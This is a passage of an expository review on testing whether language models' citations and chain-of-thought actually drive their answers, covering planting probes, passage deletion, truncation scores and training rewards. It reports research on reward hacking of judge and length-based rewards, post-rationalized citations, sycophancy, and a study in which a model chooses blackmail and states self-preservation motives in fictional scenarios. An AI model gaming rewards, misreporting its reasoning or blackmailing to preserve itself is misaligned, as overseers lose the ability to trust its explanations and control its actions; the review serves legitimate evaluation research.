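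While they spoke, the radiologists had used a cursor to trace the areas they were attending to. Adding these traces to the training data barely changed the masking result, and the difference between 4% and 6% could be chance (p = 0.46). It also did not make the model's heatmaps more like the traces, as the average correlation went from 0.083 to −0.004. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which did poorly in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, so these correlations are weak evidence about where the model got its information.

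## Testing whether cited text passages were used

A text passage is easier to alter than part of an image, because a tester can delete a sentence or change a date without leaving the grey patch or editing traces that complicate image tests. But a language model may have learned the same facts during training, so it can often answer correctly without any passage.

Suppose the forgery detector can also search news archives. It writes "The agency withdrew this photograph in May" and cites the agency's notice, which announces the withdrawal. Wallat and colleagues call this citation correct because the notice supports the sentence. But if the detector wrote the sentence from memory, the citation is not faithful, as in their example of Germany's capital. Most evaluations check only correctness, often with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another.

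According to Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation should pass two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere, the model should still cite the same passage, as long as its answer stays the same. Their experiment uses the second test.

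### The planting probe

The experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for those words.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in place.
4. The tester checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

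The copied words are usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", which states no fact by itself. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They interpret these results as post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer first and then cites passages whose words match it.

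Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on smaller models. They required exactly one citation per sentence and copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. They found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original and checked its citation. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

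### Why the probe needs a control

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

The table shows the range across four datasets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which the others in the study were trained.

| Passage that receives the words | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Difference in points |
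|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 2.9% to 14.8% | 0% | +2.9 to +14.8 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 2.2% to 10.8% | 0% to 0.9% | +2.1 to +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 79% to 90% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original input. Because the model always picks its most likely next token, it then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The second row needed new runs because swapping in an unrelated passage changes the input even before anyone plants words in it. Across all four models, only 17 of these 7,625 runs cited the unrelated passage.

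The rates of 79% to 90% in the last row are an artefact of how passages were selected and citations counted, so they are not strong evidence of post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the first answer already cited, then counted any citation to them in the second answer. Without planted words, every answer still cited them. When they counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

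Wallat and colleagues did not run this control. They describe counting citations for the copied statement, so the artefact may not explain their 55%. But they calculated their rates only from answers in which the copied words reappeared, which they took as a sign that the model had made the same statement again. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody plants them, so their reappearance does not show that planting had any effect.

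### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly asked whether reinforcement learning for correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it to answer questions. They turned off searching and gave all four models the same five passages for each question, so that differences in retrieval could not affect the result.

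They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. The table gives the attributable rate for words planted in retrieved but uncited passages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
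| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did detectably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On NQ, a 7-point improvement would have halved the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. On RAGTruth, the original rate was 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible.

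These agents were rewarded for correct answers, not for citing. R-Search's reward also covered steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on whether a citation named the passage a sentence was based on. The study is therefore evidence that rewarding correct answers does not improve citations. It does not test the effect of rewarding citations.

The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they had learned to search over several turns in their own format. Here they had to write a single answer with numbered citations. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the rates for the two models come from somewhat different sets of questions. Khan and Bhuyan also note that they could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because they had no model fine-tuned on the same data without it.

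### What a moved citation shows

After planting, the altered passage does contain part of the claim. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, so a model that cites a passage ending in "Heath Ledger plays the" may just be following that instruction clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this interpretation but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

I think the larger problem is that the probe tests how a model chooses its citation, not where it got the answer. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. If so, the first citation was to the true source, and only the second was wrong. But a model could also answer every question from memory, cite whichever passage best supports the answer, and ignore four stray words. That model would pass the probe even though all its citations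 were post-rationalized.

The 14% on NQ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, but it does show that a few matching words can draw a citation away from a passage that supports the claim. A tester could learn more by planting the same words in scrambled order. If the citation moved just as often, the model would probably be matching words rather than reading the fragment as a statement.

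### Deleting or altering the cited passage

Deleting the cited passage tests more directly whether the model's statement depends on it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure the effect with two scores. Let r be a statement, C all the source text and E the cited sentences:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited sentences to make the statement likely. A hold near or above zero means that those sentences are enough without the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester measures the probability of the detector's sentence about the withdrawn photograph:

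| | All passages | Notice deleted | Only the notice | Drop | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that relied on the notice | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 2.30 | −0.22 |
| Detector that already knew | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The second detector has a good hold score, because the sentence is likely whatever passages it receives. Only the drop distinguishes the two.

A small drop when a passage is removed does not prove that the model ignored it. Another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have used the passage but be able to produce the fact from memory without it. Changing the fact helps with the second problem. If the tester changes "May" to "June" in a cited notice and the model then writes "June", it must have taken the month from the notice. If it still writes "May", it may have ignored the notice, or it may have rejected the new month because it conflicted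 with the model's memory.

Planting and deletion work best together. In the Joker example, after the citation has moved, a tester could delete the Ledger article and the plot summary one at a time. If the answer changed only when the article was deleted, the model would be using one passage and citing another. If neither deletion changed the answer, the model probably knew it already.

### How one model decides whether to cite

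Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, along with one document that either contained the answer or was irrelevant. The prompt told it to cite the document only if it used information from it. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other to see which of them change the output. They scored each patch as

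score = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

where d is how strongly the model prefers to begin a citation instead of ending the sentence. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means that it has no effect.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and information about the match then reached "Uganda" in the question. Patching the values at "Uganda" in the question could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision.

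Van Dort and Heuss also restored over 90% of missing citations by multiplying the outputs of the relevant components by 1.2, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, which fits the word-matching interpretation of the planting probe.

The evidence is limited to one model and mostly to prompts with a single document, so it mainly concerns whether the model cites, not which passage it chooses. Matching names is also a reasonable way to judge whether a document is relevant. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish whether the answers themselves came from the document.

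### Rewards for supported citations

Training can reward citations directly, and most such rewards pay for support. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train models to answer from supplied documents. Apart from marks for format, their method, Ground-GRPO, gives each statement these rewards:

- 0.5 if it contains a correct answer.
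- Another 0.5 if an entailment model finds that the cited documents support it, or −0.5 if they do not.

A correct answer with a bad citation therefore earns only the format marks. The first stage of training uses 300 questions that can be answered from the documents. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which can't be answered from the documents, and adds a reward for refusing to answer those.

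Sim and colleagues evaluate the models with a score that averages answer correctness, appropriate refusal and citation quality. This score rose by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On ASQA, one of the test sets, the citation score of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B rose from 74.7 to 88.0. But the overall score of the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on the same set.

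Without the penalty for bad citations, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B attempted nearly every question, including those they should have refused. Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8.

These results measure whether the cited passages support the answers. Sim and colleagues did not change the documents to test whether the answers depend on them. A model that answers from memory and then attaches a supporting passage gets the same reward as one that reads the passage first. The unanswerable questions give the model some reason to use the documents, because it loses reward if it answers from memory when they lack the answer. But it could avoid that loss by recalling an answer and then checking whether a document contains it, in which case the documents would determine only whether it gives the recalled answer.

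Other citation rewards for search agents also check support and not dependence. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward in which a judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. A penalty for irrelevant citations stops the agent from simply citing everything it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses

R = (1 − α) · R_answer + α · R_answer · R_evidence

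where R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_evidence scores how well the agent identifies and cites the needed evidence, and α sets the weight of that score. A wrong answer earns nothing however good its citations are.

### Rewarding reasoning about retrieved text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward a search agent for discussing what it retrieves. Their evaluation covers three links: whether the agent's reasoning justifies its next search, whether it uses the text just retrieved, and whether it supports the final answer. They found that existing agents already did well on the first, so they trained on the other two:

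R = R_answer + 0.05 · R_retrieved + 0.02 · R_final

R_retrieved comes from a judge model that reads the retrieved text and the reasoning that follows. R_final measures whether the answer appears word for word in the last piece of reasoning. Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the reward to Search-R1's training setup and tested the results on seven question sets.

| Training | Correct answers | Uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
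|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| R_retrieved and R_final, introduced gradually | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| R_retrieved alone, introduced gradually | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| R_retrieved alone, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | – |

Introducing the R_retrieved reward gradually gave the best accuracy. Using it from the start gave the highest score for using retrieved text but lower accuracy, which Xu, Wu and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

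None of the measures labeled "faithfulness" tests whether changing the passages changes the answer. The same judge model was also used in both training and the final evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly. The judge agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from before the new training, when no agent had yet learned to raise its scores from that judge.

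The second column can be misleading. The agent with the format reward scored only 36.3% there because it often went from the retrieved text to another search without comment. But it probably used the passages, since it answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 18.1% for direct answers without search in the same study.

### Rewards based on changing the text

Two training methods include an intervention. In one, Chuang and colleagues add their drop and hold scores to choose the best of up to ten possible citations for each statement, then train the model to prefer that citation. The statements stay the same, so the method teaches the model to cite the text its statements already depend on, not to rely more on its sources.

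The average citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.9, while answer correctness barely changed (69.6 and 69.8). GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the results suggest that choosing citations for dependence also improves support, but they do not show how much dependence improved.

The model could also exploit the reward by learning to cite more, because the chosen citations tended to be longer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, training without a correction for length lowered the share of relevant citations from 77.9% to 62.9%. Training with the correction raised it from 77.9% to 82.3%.

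Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, build an intervention into the training of a search agent. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite them. If it answers "yes", the training program replaces the cited text with unrelated text and rewards the agent by the amount that the probability of "yes" falls, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.20 earns 0.70. If the agent answers "no", the program inserts a plausible, relevant passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "yes". The reward also depends on whether the cited documents exist, whether they support the answer and whether the answer is correct.

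This method rewards the agent for making the helpfulness verdict depend on the text, but doesn't require the answer to depend on it. An agent could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. A judge marked 67.2% of the trained agent's answers on HotpotQA correct, compared with 61.7% for an agent trained with the same tools and ordinary rewards. But Ma, Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned their agent on examples written by GPT-5, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. Even if it did, higher accuracy would not show that the answers depended on the cited text.

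No published study appears to have trained a model with a citation reward and then tested, by changing the passages, whether its answers to new questions depend on what it cites. Wallat and colleagues came close by testing Command R+, which Cohere trained to ground its answers, with an intervention, but they did not compare it with a version without this training. A proper test would require training copies of one model with and without the citation reward, then deleting or altering the cited passages and comparing how often each copy's answers change.

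Khan and Bhuyan propose using their probe in training, by penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This could make citations less sensitive to stray phrases, but a model might learn only to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage. A developer who tried this would need to test the model with a different intervention, such as changing a fact in the middle of the passage.

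## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A model that writes a chain-of-thought may work out its answer in the text, or it may reach the answer another way and write text that fits. To find out which, a tester changes the text, keeps the question and any image fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. Most later work builds on three versions of this test from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

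- Truncation: cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once.
- Corruption: put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Replacement: swap the reasoning for a paraphrase or a row of dots.

A large model's reliance on its written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer in over 60% of cases on algebra problems, but in under 10% on three sets of school science questions.

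### Causal Importance and Sufficiency of Reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned truncation into a continuous score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k), Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. p_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. Bernoulli(p) is the distribution of a yes/no event with probability p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. For two yes/no events it equals

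H((p_k + p_T)/2) − (H(p_k) + H(p_T))/2

where H is entropy. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for opposite certainties.

Suppose a tester cuts the forgery detector's reasoning at four points and records these invented probabilities of "fake":

| Detector | First quarter | First half | First three quarters | All | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides while writing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
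| Certain from the start | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | below 0.001 |

For the first detector, the four divergences are 0.205, 0.205, 0.085 and 0, which average 0.12. A detector that stays at 50% until its last word and then becomes certain would score only about 0.31, so 0.12 is not as low as it looks. In a puzzle with thousands of possible answers, the probability of the final answer can start near zero, so the score can come close to 1. CIR values for a two-verdict detector are therefore not comparable with those for such puzzles.

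The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses a separate model as a verifier. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning t, which leaves t′. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then follows t′ to an answer ŷ twice, once with the question q and once without:

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

If the reasoning is clear and complete, also seeing the question should not help a verifier reach the answer. SR is lenient, because a verifier can often reach the answer even when some steps are missing. The choice of verifier mattered little, as scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with the original scores.

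The detector that is certain from the start could still write a clear argument, which would give it an SR of 1 and a CIR near 0.

### What rewards for correct answers do to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. The reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Scores that started low rarely recovered.

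On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. On a task about rotating and cropping matrices, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In the extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, and by the end of training its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

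If the reasoning does nothing on tasks with low CIR and SR, a model should learn them equally well without it. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This is good support for the two scores, because they predicted which tasks didn't require reasoning.

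The 50-point figure describes these puzzles and is not a general threshold. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose 45 points (from 11% to 56%), while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A likely explanation is that rewarding correct answers improves the reasoning when the model needs it to find the answer. A forgery detector can often reach a verdict from the photograph alone, so rewarding correct verdicts may do little to make it use its written reasoning.

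### Expert examples and direct rewards

One remedy is to show the model good reasoning first. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned the small model on this reasoning, without the final answers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

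| Expert examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% in the runs with more examples. Even two examples clearly affected SR, which suggests that the model could already write usable reasoning but had no incentive to.

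The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added one of the scores to the reward for each rollout:

R = R_answer + α · SR or R = R_answer + β · CIR

To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. With α or β set to 1, the scores rose and final accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone. On tasks where the model was almost always wrong, the extra reward did not reliably help it find correct answers.

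A model could earn the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the verifier would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the trained models with a stricter version, SR−, which also removes any paraphrase of the question. The scores still rose during training, so restating the question does not account for the whole improvement.

Unlike most of the rewards described so far, CIR includes an intervention, because the training program cuts the reasoning short and checks what happens to the answer. But it has a different loophole, because it is highest when the final answer looks unlikely until late in the text. Suppose the detector recognises a forgery immediately, argues for three quarters of its reasoning that the photograph is genuine, and then reverses itself. If the probability of "fake" is 0.05 at the first three cuts and 0.95 at the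 end, CIR is 0.54, over four times the score of the detector that decided while writing.

Yu and colleagues report no such behaviour. The rewarded models wrote more concrete steps and calculations, though in less varied language. Rewarding CIR also tended to raise SR. Because this training did not reward SR, that increase is better evidence of a real improvement than the rise in CIR. The researchers repeated the CIR training with three more random seeds but lacked the resources to do the same for SR.

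### From evidence to text, and from text to answer

The puzzles contained no images, so CIR tested only whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. When a model reasons about an image, a reader also needs to know whether the written reasoning depends on the image.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) put one false sentence about an image at the start of a model's chain-of-thought, for example that a black cap is red, and let the model continue with the image still available. They tested ten vision-language models. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and after a true one. As a control, they inserted a neutral sentence in which the model says it will examine the image carefully.

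| Type of image | Correct after the neutral sentence | Correct after the false sentence | Gave the answer implied by the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Pages of mathematics | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

Even on scene questions where a model had originally given the right answer a probability above 0.99, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time, so uncertainty about the image does not fully explain the failures. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery on natural scenes rose from 50% to 86%. The models could check a claim against text much better than against an image. Recovery also differed widely between models. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the scene questions and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16%.

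*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a model that reasons about what it sees before choosing where to go. Replacing the model's reasoning while leaving the visual input unchanged cut its navigation score (F1) from 72.1% to 11.8%, but the average error in its planned paths rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

By a corruption test alone, a model that accepts the false sentence looks faithful, because its answer follows its reasoning. Yet the reasoning tells the reader nothing about the image. Consider three invented forgery detectors that all write "the lip is blurred" and answer "fake" when the lip is blurred:

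| Detector | What it writes when the lip is sharp | Verdict when someone changes the text to contradict the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the lip, then reasons from its text | "The lip is sharp" | Follows the text |
| Writes "blurred" about every photograph | "The lip is blurred" | Follows the text |
| Judges the lip directly | "The lip is sharp" | Follows the photograph |

Changing the text cannot separate the first two detectors, and changing the lip and letting the detector write again cannot separate the first from the third. A tester needs both interventions. Let c be the original lip, c′ the altered one, t(c) the text that the detector writes after seeing c, and f(c, t) the probability of "fake" given a photograph and a text. The total effect of altering the lip splits into two parts:

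f(c, t(c)) − f(c′, t(c′)) = [f(c, t(c)) − f(c, t(c′))] + [f(c, t(c′)) − f(c′, t(c′))]

The first bracket is the effect that passes through the text, and the second is the effect that goes directly from the photograph to the verdict. The earlier experiments replaced image crops and let the model continue, so they measured this kind of total without separating the two effects.

Lyu and colleagues also examined why models accepted the false sentence. Models that did so still paid attention to the object in question but almost never questioned the sentence. Consistent with this, amplifying attention to the image changed recovery by only −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points. Adding a sentence about checking the claim against the image helped on natural scenes, but it also made some models reject true statements.

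Fine-tuning worked better. Training InternVL3.5-8B on examples of catching a false sentence raised its recovery rate from 61.1% to 88.4%. A control trained on the same questions with true sentences reached 69.6%. The improvement carried over to false sentences in a first-person phrasing absent from the training data.

This kind of training may conflict with a reward for CIR, since it teaches a model to overrule its own text, while the reward favors answers that depend on that text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found some sign of this conflict. When they removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, the models whose answers depended most on single sentences were also more prone to give in to a user's mistaken suggestions (sycophancy). Yu and colleagues did not train vision-language models, so the effect of a CIR reward on false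 statements about images is unknown.

### Consistency as well as influence

A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will give its original answer. A simple corruption test then counts the reasoning as unused, even if the model read it closely. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore examine how the model gets from the inserted text to its answer. They start the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong conclusion, and apply two conditions:

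- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or a later part says what was wrong with an earlier one.
- Causal influence: the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer.

To pass, a model must be consistent both with and without the inserted argument, and the argument must influence the model. Han and colleagues count only cases where the argument contradicts the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

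Han and colleagues tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems, and 49.7% of the outputs failed. Pass rates ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, they were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. For example, a model might reason to the flawed conclusion and then give the correct answer without explaining the change. Accuracy predicted the pass rate poorly once they adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

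Under the published formula, a model fails if it explains what is wrong with the argument and returns to its original conclusion. Its reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't meet the definition of causal influence because the argument changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. Some of the failures may therefore be good reasoning, though inconsistency caused more failures than lack of influence.

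For someone designing a reward, the most useful result is a comparison of versions of the same model. The table shows pass rates.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning lowered the pass rate by 10 to 14 points in both families. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards depended on format and correct answers, not on whether the reasoning led to the answer. They also applied a published reward for step-by-step reasoning to the outputs of four DeepSeek models. Inconsistent outputs scored 0.67 on average and consistent ones 0.63, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

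Basu and Chakraborty reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Removing a single sentence of reasoning changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, but rarely changed the answers of most general-purpose models. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But they compare models from different companies, which differ in much more than their use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison within families is stronger evidence about training. The two tests also measure different things, since a model's answer may depend on every sentence of its reasoning even if the model fails to explain why it rejects a false one. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the task requires written reasoning.

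### Altered reasoning as unnatural input

All of these tests either give the model text it did not write or cut its own text short. The answer may then change only because the text is strange, and Barez and colleagues consider distinguishing this from a real effect of the altered step an open problem.

Strange text can also have too little effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand, by other models or in other runs of the same model barely changed how often it chose blackmail. The effects were much larger, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail, when the researchers instead sampled the model repeatedly at that point in its reasoning and picked sentences with the intended meaning.

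If a model's answer stays the same after its written reasoning is edited, the model may have rejected the new text, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignores its own reasoning. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that favoured an option Claude Opus 4.5 normally turns down, such as blockbuster games over indie games. The model moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign when asked.

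Lyu and colleagues' test with a neutral sentence addresses part of the objection, because inserting a sentence did little harm unless it was false. Models also accepted the false sentence more often when it began "Looking at the image", as their own reasoning might. The main experiment used plainer sentences, so if anything it understates how readily the models follow their text.

Another difficulty is that a model can write a deleted idea again as it continues reasoning. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer came back, then measured the effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The self-preservation statements seem to have been closer to post-rationalization than to the model's motive, although they read like a motive.

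For the forgery detector, the best replacement would be a sentence such as "the lip is sharp" that the detector itself generates when given the blurred photograph. If hundreds of samples contain no such sentence, the tester has to write one and treat a null result with caution.

Researchers can also check the tests on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the copy's own false fact. Truncation, corruption and the other methods they tried often did no better than chance. Scores based on changes in probability did better than scores that only record whether the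 answer changed, which favours a measure like CIR.

### Answers that survive truncation

Many answers stay the same when most of the reasoning is removed. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai (2026) took correct solutions that four reasoning models wrote for two sets of mathematics problems and cut steps from the end. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps could be removed without changing the answer, and in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the typical solution needed only its first step. The later steps were unnecessary for the answer, but they may still have been accurate checks of it.

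Removing one step at a time can be even more misleading. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of a set of school mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, so it clearly needed to write something. Yet Basu and Chakraborty found that removing any one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The remaining sentences were enough for it to reach the same answer.

An explanation may be true even when the answer stays the same after all the reasoning is removed. The third detector in the table above judges the lip directly and then describes it correctly. Its CIR would be close to zero, but its verdict does depend on the blur it mentions. Lanham and colleagues likewise say of their own tests that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, although there is less reason to expect it.

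Zaman and Srivastava provide some evidence that this happens in real models. They took cases where a model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, and trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the chains. The answer seems to have relied on the information in that step, even though the model did not need to write it down. The criterion is lenient because one such step per chain is enough, and the training may also damage related knowledge. The rates were lower for Gemma-3-4B, whose answers were more sensitive to losing the written text.

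A low CIR therefore means that the detector did not need its text to reach the verdict. To learn whether the text is still accurate about the verdict, a tester has to sharpen the lip in the photograph and see whether the description and the verdict change together.

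## Whether the explanation names what influenced the answer, and training it to

Sharpening the lip tests a factor that the explanation mentions, but it cannot reveal one that the explanation omits, such as the bookshelf or the file format. To test for omissions, a tester can add something to the input, then record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the addition.

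### The insertion test

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 75 language models by inserting single words into questions. One question described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the description didn't settle the question. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention the word "greyish".

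Suppose a tester adds a caption, such as "Posted by a satire account", to each of 100 photographs, and runs the forgery detector with and without it. Influence means that the verdict changes, and mention means that the explanation refers to the caption. The invented results are:

| | Caption mentioned | Caption not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16 | 4 |
| Verdict unchanged | 8 | 72 |

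Many studies report only the share of influential factors that explanations mention, here 16 of 20, or 80%. This ignores the 8 explanations that cite a caption with no effect. The correlation between influence and mention uses all four cells:

φ = (16 × 72 − 4 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 24 × 76) ≈ 0.66

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced a correlation of this kind, on the grounds that a useful explanation also leaves out factors that had no effect. It measured influence by how far the model's probabilities moved. Siegel and colleagues replaced this with a yes-or-no measure, which doesn't require access to probabilities and accounts for 92% of the variance in the original score.

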